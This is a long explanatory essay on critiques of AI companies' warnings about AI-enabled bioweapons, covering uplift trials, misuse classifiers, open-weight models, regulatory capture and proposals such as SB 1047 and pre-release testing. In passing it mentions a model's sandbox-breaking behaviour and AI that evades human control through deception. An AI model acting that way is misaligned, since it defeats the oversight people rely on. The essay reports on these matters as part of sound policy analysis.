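# Political and economic critiques of warnings about AI and bioweapons

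## What do critics say lies behind warnings of AI-enabled bioweapons?

Since 2023 the heads of leading AI companies have warned that their products could help people make biological weapons, which are germs or toxins prepared for use against others. Many biosecurity researchers share the worry, and governments have begun to act on it. Some critics dispute the science, doubting that a chatbot removes the obstacles that have kept such attacks rare. Other critics ask who benefits from the fear. They point out that the companies giving the warning also sell the models, ask for the rules and run most of the tests. This is a motive critique, an argument that a claim deserves less trust because of what the claimant stands to gain.

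### The warning

On July 25, 2023, Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He wrote in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI models could help people make biological weapons. Some steps in making such a weapon require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in a textbook, and he said the models of the day could fill in some of those steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extending the trend by two to three years, he saw a "substantial risk" that models would supply all the missing pieces unless developers and governments put safeguards in place. Reuters reported that senators of both parties were alarmed, but also that Amodei had said AI could not yet help to build such a weapon.

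Amodei described the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing on the rest. That is a defensible way to handle dangerous information, but it left everyone else unable to check the claim, and people who cannot check a claim tend to ask about the person making it. In the same testimony, he asked for tighter control of advanced chips, strict security standards for stored models, a legal duty to pass safety tests before releasing a new model, and public money for the science of testing, with the US standards agency NIST in charge. He conceded that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially.

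Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay (Fortune, 2026). He argued that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability. A virologist with a doctorate has the ability, but usually also a career, a disciplined temperament and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who might otherwise attack a school has the motive but lacks the skill. A model could give such a person the ability by coaching them through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer fix a computer. Amodei said he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one became feasible. But he feared that, across millions of people and a few years, someone might succeed, and that a single success could cause millions of casualties.

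There are good reasons to doubt parts of these warnings, whatever the motives of the people giving them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* pointed out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet attacks remain extremely rare. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, told the publication that most of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. One example is DNA synthesis screening, in which sellers of made-to-order genetic material check what a customer is ordering and who the customer is. Amodei supports mandatory screening, and cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. In his view, the best objection to his own case is that people who could misuse a model may not choose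 to, since a months-long biological project suits few violent people. He found that too flimsy a protection to rely on.

### Uplift, and two kinds of model

Much of the technical dispute is about uplift, which is how much more a person can do towards a biological weapon with an AI model than with the internet, books and other tools alone. A model that only repeats an available textbook provides very little uplift. Testers measure uplift by dividing volunteers into groups and giving the model to only some of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how Anthropic did this. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

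Deloitte scored a document, so its trial provides little evidence about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. This matters because Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) reviewed the field in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and concluded that uplift so far appears mainly in digital tasks, while hands-on laboratory work remains a substantial barrier.

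A developer's ability to limit uplift depends on how it releases its models. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, and customers use it over the internet, so the developer can add a misuse classifier, a separate model that checks inputs and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, block most biology research tasks and pass them to another Claude model. Vetted organisations can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser restrictions.

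Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer can neither monitor it nor recall it. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei listed the repurposing of powerful open-source models among the ways bad actors might get around the precautions of responsible companies. Open-weight developers understandably resent this, because if the law required monitoring of every user, they could not comply, while competitors that host their own models could.

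The other distinction is between chatbots and biological design tools. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude process language and have some information on nearly every subject. A biological design tool works on biological material in digital form, and might predict the shape of a protein or propose a new genetic sequence. A familiar example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-prediction system, which takes training to use. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in its database and understood little of the results. Roughly speaking, chatbots give more people skills that others already have, while design tools expand what specialists can create. AI agents that operate design tools for users are starting to make this distinction less clear.

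Most warnings from AI companies concern chatbots, yet many biological design tools circulate with no company overseeing their use. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools and examined 57 leading ones in detail. Of the 57, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and 61.5% of the tools that the survey classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. A critic may fairly ask why public debate focuses so much on chatbots. The reason could be commercial, or companies could be talking about the products they build and test.

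### What developers now claim about their own models

Since July 2025, OpenAI has treated its most capable models as "High" in biology, its rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company applied the label as a precaution, without claiming proof that the models could do this. Transformer reported that in December 2025 OpenAI still described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of giving novices such help.

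Anthropic introduced stricter protections in mid-2025, starting with Claude Opus 4, after tests that Amodei summarised as "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. It now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capability could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. A CB-2 model could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, it reached the same view of a sister model in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

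The November model did not change the verdict. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on the company's test results, cites an exercise in which expert teams worked with the model for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agreed that the model belonged below CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what number would have put it above. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the September decision from public evidence, pointed out that the decision depended on human-intensive evaluations, which outsiders cannot easily repeat.

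The period covered by Amodei's forecast to the Senate ended in July 2026. CB-1 matches that forecast only in part, because meaningful help with a known weapon is much less than supplying every missing piece. Most of the testing behind the CB-1 judgment also took place inside Anthropic, so the company has largely assessed its own forecast.

### Who is involved, and what they might gain

The most prominent warnings come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Open-weight developers, including DeepSeek and, for some of its models, Meta, have the most to lose from rules that assume a developer can control its model after release. Philanthropic funders, the best known of which is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), pay for research and advocacy on AI risk. Think tanks such as RAND turn these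 concerns into policy proposals. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, raised similar concerns in the Senate four months before Amodei did. Third-party evaluators, such as the non-profit SecureBio and the British government's AI Security Institute, test developers' models for dangerous capabilities. Officials decide which warnings lead to laws, and some have previously worked for one of the other groups.

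Critics say that these people and organisations stand to gain favourable rules, money or attention. On rules, they accuse frontier developers of inviting regulation that they can afford but smaller rivals cannot. That would be regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to serve some or all of the regulated firms instead of the public. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made this accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, though he was objecting to its warnings about AI in general, not only those about bioweapons. In response, Amodei can cite two state laws that Anthropic supported, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption protects start-ups but not large competitors that release open weights, so it only partly answers the complaint.

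Organizations other than AI companies also have a financial interest in the warnings. Research institutes that study AI and biological weapons need grants, evaluators need contracts, and government testing offices need budgets, all of which would be harder to get if the danger turned out to be small. Amodei's request for public spending on measurement would have benefited these organizations more directly than it benefited Anthropic. People who work on a real danger also need salaries, so a financial interest is a reason to examine their warnings but weak evidence that the warnings are exaggerated.

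A company that calls its product dangerous also draws attention to it by implying that it is powerful. Quartz described Amodei's essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Observer, writing when Anthropic was nearing a valuation of $350 billion, reported that the company had used its safety standards to set itself apart from OpenAI and xAI. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic presented Fable 5 as more capable than any model it had ever made generally available, and in the next paragraph wrote that "releasing a model this capable comes with risks". The example it gave was cyberattack, but critics have this pairing of power and danger in mind. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic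 says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A reader could take that news as public service or as advertising, and the announcement alone could not settle which it was.

The expense of acting on the warning counts against this criticism. Amodei said Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. Blocked requests also annoy paying customers. A company that wanted only publicity could have got it for less money. Still, a company might earn the money back through a better reputation, so the expense suggests the warnings are not purely for show but does not rule out subtler forms of self-interest.

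### Three strengths of the charge

People who accuse a company of hyping the danger often don't say exactly what they mean. The harshest charge is that the speaker knowingly claims more danger than he believes in. A milder charge is that the speaker is sincere, but self-interest leads him to interpret ambiguous results in the way that is profitable. A third possibility is selection, which requires neither dishonesty nor biased judgment. Funders and employers may pick people who already believe in the danger, and even if those people do honest work, the field ends up more worried than equally competent scientists chosen without regard to their views would be.

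A critic who thinks Amodei's figure of a doubling or tripling in the likelihood of success is too high would need different evidence for each possible explanation. To show knowing exaggeration, she would need something like an internal memo with a lower estimate, and proof that he had read it. If self-interest had biased a sincere belief, the memos would match the public statement, so she would do better to give the trial's raw results to analysts with no stake in the answer and see whether their estimates were consistently lower than the company's. To show selection, she could examine the people involved rather than the figure: what the trial's designers thought before Anthropic hired them, whether sceptical biologists applied for the same jobs and grants and failed to get them, and whether scientists from outside that circle would have designed a different test.

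Evidence for one charge can weaken another. Fortune noted that Amodei has warned of catastrophic AI risks, including bioweapons, for years. That long record makes it less likely that he invented the fear for a product launch. It also fits the charge that AI companies select for worried people, since a company founded by such people will tend to hire more of them.

The charges also differ in how much they reduce trust. A proven lie makes everything else the speaker has said on the subject less credible. If the speaker is sincere but biased, their claims deserve less weight and should be checked against someone else's measurements. If experts were selected for their views, each one's testimony is still as credible as before, but agreement among fifty of them is much weaker evidence than fifty independent opinions, because they may all have been chosen for the same view.

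Self-interest does not always lead companies to raise the alarm, since declaring that a threshold has been crossed may commit them to expensive precautions. thezvi accepted the decision on CB-2 but accused Anthropic of "motivated grasping at straws" over a separate threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, complaining that the company had made its model look less dangerous than it was.

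## Could rules against biological misuse shield large AI developers from competition?

Economists explained why a company might welcome regulation long before anyone applied the argument to AI. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued that industries seek regulation because governments can pay subsidies, support prices, keep newcomers out and hold back substitute products. Politicians need votes and money. A few firms that each stand to gain a lot will organise to supply both, while millions of customers who each lose a few dollars barely notice. Stigler therefore expected most regulation to serve the industry it covers.

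Safety rules cost the regulated firms money, but a large firm can still profit from them. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains how. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large firm's cost of serving each customer and $5 to the costs of its smaller rivals. The rivals raise their prices, so the large firm can charge, say, $3 more without losing business and earn $2 more on each sale. Broadly, the firm gains if the rule raises the price it can charge by more than it raises its average cost. In 1968, Oliver Williamson had described a similar case in American coal mining. Big mechanised mines could profit from a high industry-wide wage because small mines needed more labour for each ton. A regulatory moat is the advantage a firm has when a rule costs its rivals more than it costs the firm.

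Bruce Yandle, who had worked as an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, added a political explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they had no legal competition on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could repeat in public, and the two groups never had to meet. Anthropic's critics in effect accuse it of playing both parts. But the Baptists in Yandle's story could be right about drinking, so showing that someone profits from a law does not show that the law is bad.

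### The price of compliance

By October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, critics were arguing that AI licensing could protect large developers from competition. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who testified to senators about AI and biosecurity that September, had drafted his own licensing plan and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime. "It concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further," she said. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, summed up the message to lawmakers as "You should be scared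 out of your mind, and only I can help you."

Mike Levine, a spokesman for the funder Open Philanthropy, replied that rules aimed only at frontier models would have the opposite effect, imposing costs on companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and helping start-ups and independent researchers whose less dangerous systems fell outside the rules. Frontier developers also disagreed with one another about licensing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to adopt it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners", an objection much like Raji's.

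Raji and Levine were describing different rules. The illustrative figures below show how much the difference matters if testing, reporting and security checks cost every covered developer $20 million a year, whatever its size.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue if the rule covers everyone | Cost if the rule exempts firms under $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | nothing |
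| $400 million | 5% | nothing |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $2 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the rule covers everyone, Raji is right. The cost would be negligible for the largest firm but would take two-fifths of the smallest firm's revenue. Unlike the extra $5 per customer in the earlier example, a fixed cost like this gives a small rival no particular reason to raise its prices, but a rival that can't cover it will close, sell itself to a larger company or never start.

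The exemption turns the smallest firm's disadvantage into a $20 million cost advantage over the largest, so Levine is right about start-ups. But the firm with $600 million in revenue gets no relief, and it pays 33 times as large a share of its revenue as the firm with $20 billion. A company whose revenue grew from $490 million to $510 million would cross the threshold and spend the whole increase on compliance. Lawmakers could soften that jump by phasing the duties in. As it stands, the exemption removes the barrier for start-ups but leaves the largest developers protected from the mid-sized companies most likely to catch them.

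David Sacks made the best-known version of the charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and held it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was answering an essay in which Clark had described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). In a May 2025 podcast, Sacks had also cited Anthropic's bioweapon warnings as an example of a legitimate worry turned into a headline, according to the website Freedom Bunker.

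A week after the October post, Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, replied that Anthropic had supported the $500 million exemption in California's SB 53 and had proposed an early version of it. He had earlier told an interviewer, "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition," according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The accusation of capture had evidently affected what the company would support.

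Amodei also argued that hurting start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them are its customers. This reply is weaker, because most of those customers build products on top of Claude, and a company can want many such customers and still want very few start-ups to train competing models.

Anthropic's later proposals would exempt more firms. In July 2025 it suggested covering developers with revenue of around $100 million a year or spending of around $1 billion, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Its *Advanced AI Framework* for US lawmakers, published in June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), set the revenue figure at $500 million and added a compute threshold. The rules would cover only developers that used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and also met the test for revenue or research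 spending. Covered developers would have to assess their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including biological weapons, publish a risk report every six months and hire an independent evaluator. Most of that work depends on how many models a company releases rather than how many customers it has, so the assumption of a fixed cost is roughly fair.

A start-up with rich investors and no revenue could still come under these rules by spending more than $1 billion a year on research, but the $20 million bill would be less than 2% of that spending. Computing power is a far greater obstacle than paperwork for a company trying to build frontier models, and Amodei himself says that the need for it naturally concentrates economic power in AI. Anthropic was reportedly taking in revenue at a yearly rate of $65 billion by August 2026, so $20 million would be about 0.03% of its revenue. The burden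 would be larger for a smaller rival, but it would not cripple one that could afford to challenge Anthropic.

The exemption weakens safety, which supporters of these rules discuss too little. A model that could coach someone through making a biological weapon is just as dangerous if its developer earns only $50 million a year. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that lawmakers might eventually use a threshold based on capability. If they did so and dropped the revenue test, a small developer with an unusually efficient model would have to pay, and the 40% in the table would apply again. As training gets cheaper, it becomes harder for a rule to both protect small firms and cover every dangerous model.

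### Safeguards that open-weight developers cannot run

A developer that hosts its own model can run a misuse classifier and close the accounts of people who seem to be working on a weapon. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can leave the classifier out, and has no account to close. If a law required these safeguards, an open-weight developer could not comply while continuing to release its weights, however much it spent.

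The safeguards are expensive for hosted developers as well. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers make up close to 5% of the cost of running some models, which cuts into its profit margins. Observer reported projected 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, implying costs of about $2.7 billion. If all of that had gone on running models, and every model had carried the full 5% all year, the classifiers would have cost about $135 million, or 3% of revenue. This is a rough upper bound. Both assumptions overstate the cost, and Anthropic only began using the classifiers in mid-2025, so the true figure must have been lower. It could still have been well above the $20 million in the earlier example.

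This cost grows with use, unlike the cost of a reporting duty. A smaller rival that hosts its models, with $50 million in revenue and the same margin, would also pay at most 3% of revenue, or $1.5 million, plus the cost of building or licensing the classifier. So a classifier requirement would do fairly little to protect Anthropic from such companies. It would mainly affect companies that give their weights away.

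Anthropic's willingness to bear this cost voluntarily counts in its favour, but it also gives the company a commercial reason to want a law. Anthropic has already paid for its classifiers, so making them compulsory would add little to its costs, while competitors without them would lose their cost advantage. Amodei has urged other companies to adopt similar protections, which would make sense whether Anthropic sincerely wanted to stop bioweapons or wanted to avoid being undercut.

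Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies that he wants to ban open-weight models. In July 2026 dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, jointly asked the US government to leave these models unrestricted. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the most prominent company not to join them, and quoted Amodei as saying he had "never advocated" a ban. In August he said he favoured rules that would leave room for open-weight models while addressing their specific risks.

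Anthropic's framework does not ban open weights, but one of its tests would be harder for open-weight models to pass. Under one option, a government agency could act if a model "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards active. If two models had the same knowledge of dangerous biology, a hosted one might pass because its classifier blocks the worst requests, while an open-weight one would have to pass on its underlying abilities, since users can remove any protections its developer adds. One remedy in the framework, restricting access to a model already in use, is also impossible once people have copies. Anthropic says that an agency should hold equally capable models to the same standards, and formally it would, but open-weight developers would still fail more often.

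Whether that is unfair depends more on biology and computer science than on economics. If the open-weight model gives novices dangerous help, it fails because it is more dangerous in use, and the developer loses business because the rule is preventing harm. If the help is trivial, the rule removes a competitor with little safety benefit. The wording of the rule also matters. A legal duty to run a classifier shuts out open weights altogether. A limit on the help a released model can give would let a developer try other methods, such as leaving hazardous biology out of the training data, provided the model stayed within the limit after users retrained it.

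Sacks opposes even this on principle. In August 2026 he wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's side thought it "too powerful to centralize" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). This is a real disagreement about power, so proof that a particular model was dangerous would not end it.

### Waiting for approval

In the summer of 2026 Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published plans for outside scrutiny of frontier models before release. All three cited dangerous biological capabilities among their reasons, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The forum would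 certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis modelled his proposal on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would at first voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The tests would cover biological threats, and the rules could apply to open and closed models from any country. Models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt.

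That exemption is narrower than Anthropic's. Hassabis would define the frontier by benchmark performance, so a start-up that built a frontier-class model cheaply would have to submit it however little money it made. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, and that start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, called the Hassabis plan a "self-serving roadmap" (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*).

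Sacks at first thought the plan had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. By August he was calling it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn reported that Sacks predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". On his podcast, Sacks said that self-regulation had been a "total fig leaf" for a new government agency, and that such agencies take years to approve new products.

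A queue for pre-release testing can protect incumbents. A company with a successful model keeps earning while its next one waits. A new company waiting to release its first frontier model must pay wages and computing bills, perhaps with no income, and its model may look dated by the time it is released. Hassabis mentioned 30 days, but he set no deadline for a verdict once passing became compulsory, so the wait would grow if testers fell behind.

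Sacks's main objection to the queue, however, is that he fears delay would hand the lead to China, which fits awkwardly with the charge of capture. In June he put America's advantage at "six to nine months", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, so a 30-day wait would use up between a ninth and a sixth of it. But the companies in the queue would mostly be the American leaders. If approval slowed them as badly as Sacks predicts, they would benefit only if it hurt their domestic rivals more and foreign competitors could not take advantage.

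Amodei answered in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies while helping smaller competitors. Kahn sided with him, pointing out that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000, though he conceded that chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant doesn't take billions of dollars in computing power, and losing one competitor matters more in an industry with only a handful of serious ones.

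The leading companies already faced an informal process, which gave them another reason to want a formal one. In June the Commerce Department's restrictions on foreign users had led Anthropic to disable its two newest models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. Eastland and Cook wrote in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that an industry-backed regulator would give them more certainty. It would also let them help set the standards. Hassabis proposed that the testing body develop its first evaluations in consultation with frontier developers and write its own later. Until then, the companies with the most to gain could help design evaluations that suited the way they already worked.

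Capture can also produce a weak regulator. FINRA's critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, complain that it is too lenient with the brokerage firms that fund it. The consultancy SLCG identified at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved a "restricted" label in the first year FINRA could apply one, but FINRA had labelled none. Three critics of the AI industry, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), had raised a similar worry about Amodei a year earlier in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*. They feared that a weak federal law, written to suit the industry, would stop states from passing stronger ones. Such a law would benefit AI companies, but it wouldn't shield them from competition, because rivals could easily comply with it too.

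Anthropic's recent positions partly address that worry. In its framework, the company opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures, and says compliance should not protect a company from being sued under state law. It also offers ways to limit the agency's power, such as letting the agency act only on specified violations or requiring it to go to court. A company seeking regulatory capture would more likely ask for legal immunity and for a regulator that had broad discretion and that the company could influence.

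In September, after Amodei called for the industry to "pace the frontier", Sacks told him and Altman that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. If they waited for regulation instead, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). This is a fair challenge to anyone who says that only the government can act. But a company that slows down alone may be overtaken, and two dominant firms that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, which Sacks did not want to relax for them.

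Anthropic did some of what he asked. In a November 30 essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he also called for laws that would let the government block unsafe models and might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. A wait that applied only to the leaders would give others time to catch up, while one that applied to everyone near the frontier would tend to keep them in their current order.

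Sacks replied that the capture "could not be more obvious" and that Anthropic's lobbyists were working for something other than what Amodei had written. Lobbying records that supported this claim would be better evidence than the essay. TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported the testing and auditing proposals but doubted that they would be effective, because a developer could comply with their wording while ignoring their purpose.

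None of the three plans had become federal law by December 2, when *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) listed pre-release testing and a FINRA-style body among the ideas under discussion. Ramzanali and Lenhart wanted a new agency that would promote competition as well as test for safety. Such an agency would at least be responsible for noticing when a safety rule helped the companies it was meant to restrain.

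### What makes a safety rule a moat

A rule protects the largest developers only if it applies to companies that might otherwise take business from them and hurts those companies more. It can cost them a larger share of their revenue, delay them when a delay would do the most harm, or require something they cannot do because of how they release their models. They must also have no cheaper way to comply. These conditions apply whether or not the rule's supporters are sincere.

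The largest developers must also pick up the customers their rivals lose, which is less certain than critics tend to assume. The industry letter defending open weights followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American systems. If Congress stopped American companies from releasing such models while Americans could still download Kimi K3, much of the demand might go to its developer, Moonshot, rather than Anthropic or OpenAI. Hassabis's plan would cover foreign models, but a government would find it much harder to stop people from copying a file than to stop a company from selling a service.

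Testing and reporting duties that exempt firms below a high revenue threshold give large developers little protection from competition, and mostly from mid-sized firms. Requiring user monitoring for every model with dangerous biological knowledge would protect them much more, if governments could enforce the rule abroad. A biosecurity expert with no stake in any AI company might also propose this rule if she believed that open-weight models gave novices serious help.

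## Is bioweapon risk a way to win wider regulation of AI?

Many lawmakers are reluctant to regulate software, but fear of a man-made epidemic can change that. Some critics think this is why biology features so heavily in arguments about AI. In their view, the danger may be small, but it persuades lawmakers to consider rules that reach far beyond biology. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made a version of this complaint in April 2024. Its paper *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* pointed out that legislators who wanted a federal agency with broad oversight of AI developers had cited biothreats as a main concern.

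### Why biology persuades

Almost everyone already agrees that germ warfare is wrong, whereas a senator who worries about AI and jobs has to argue about whether the losses are real, who caused them and whether the government should step in. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans making and stockpiling them. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a 1989 American statute that made it a crime to develop or possess biological agents for use as a weapon, with a maximum sentence of life in prison.

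Federal agencies also already deal with the threat of bioweapons. The FBI investigates it, health officials regulate laboratories that keep the most dangerous germs, and the Department of Homeland Security plans for an attack. Congress can give these agencies a new duty, but it would have to create a new field of regulation to deal with AI systems that deceive their operators.

Biological attacks have identifiable victims and culprits. Five people died after someone posted anthrax to senators and news outlets in 2001, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. That case does not fit the warning about chatbots well, because the attacker was an expert who needed no coaching. Quiroz-Gutierrez also cites a study that put biological attacks at 0.02% of all historical terrorist attacks. But lawmakers respond much more to how bad an attack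 could be than to how often attacks happen.

Both American parties respond in this way. Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing plan together in 2023, and the main biosecurity bill now before the Senate also has backers from both parties. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the progress of DNA screening policy partly to rare agreement between the two parties on national security.

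None of this makes the danger less real, since countries banned biological weapons because of the harm they can do. But someone who wants broad AI rules has good reason to start with bioweapons, even if they worry more about another risk.

### From a biological worry to a general threshold

President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which RAND researchers helped to draft, set a general rule for "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as large, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, and gave three examples of such threats. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to design, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

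Officials could not easily tell in advance which models would do any of this, so the order relied on a compute threshold. A company that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model had to tell the government about the training, its protections against theft and the results of its safety tests, including any tests of help with biological weapons. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower.

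The lower reporting threshold, which applied to specialist tools for work on proteins and genomes, is evidence that the drafters cared about biology for its own sake. It was of no use to anyone who only wanted an excuse to supervise chatbots. The order also commissioned studies of how AI might increase biological risk, as CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* explains, and led to a federal framework for DNA synthesis screening. But companies had to report any general model that passed 10^26 operations, even if it had no knowledge of biology. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

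California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent "critical harm". The definition of critical harm first listed the creation or use of a CBRN weapon in a way that caused mass casualties. It then listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, comparable harm from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight, and other harms of similar gravity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is roughly a legal test for uplift.

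The bill would have required developers to run safety tests, hire independent auditors every year and build in a way to shut a model down. According to Gizmodo's *California Governor Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Preventing Catastrophic Harms*, in the most serious cases the state could have sought damages of up to 10% of the cost of training, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million. Supporters thought this was modest. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi wrote that the safeguards mostly required developers to have a policy, disclose it and follow it.

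SB 1047 had no lower threshold for biological models. The developer of a genome model trained for $5 million would have had no duties under the bill, however dangerous the model was, while the biggest chatbots would have been covered regardless of their capabilities in biology. This is the best evidence in the bill for the critics, since Wiener put CBRN weapons first in the definition of critical harm but then regulated models by size. An innocent explanation is that he was aiming at companies rich enough to comply and did not want to burden university laboratories.

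Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he warned that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous or more so. He agreed that California must not wait for a catastrophe but wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science", West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported.

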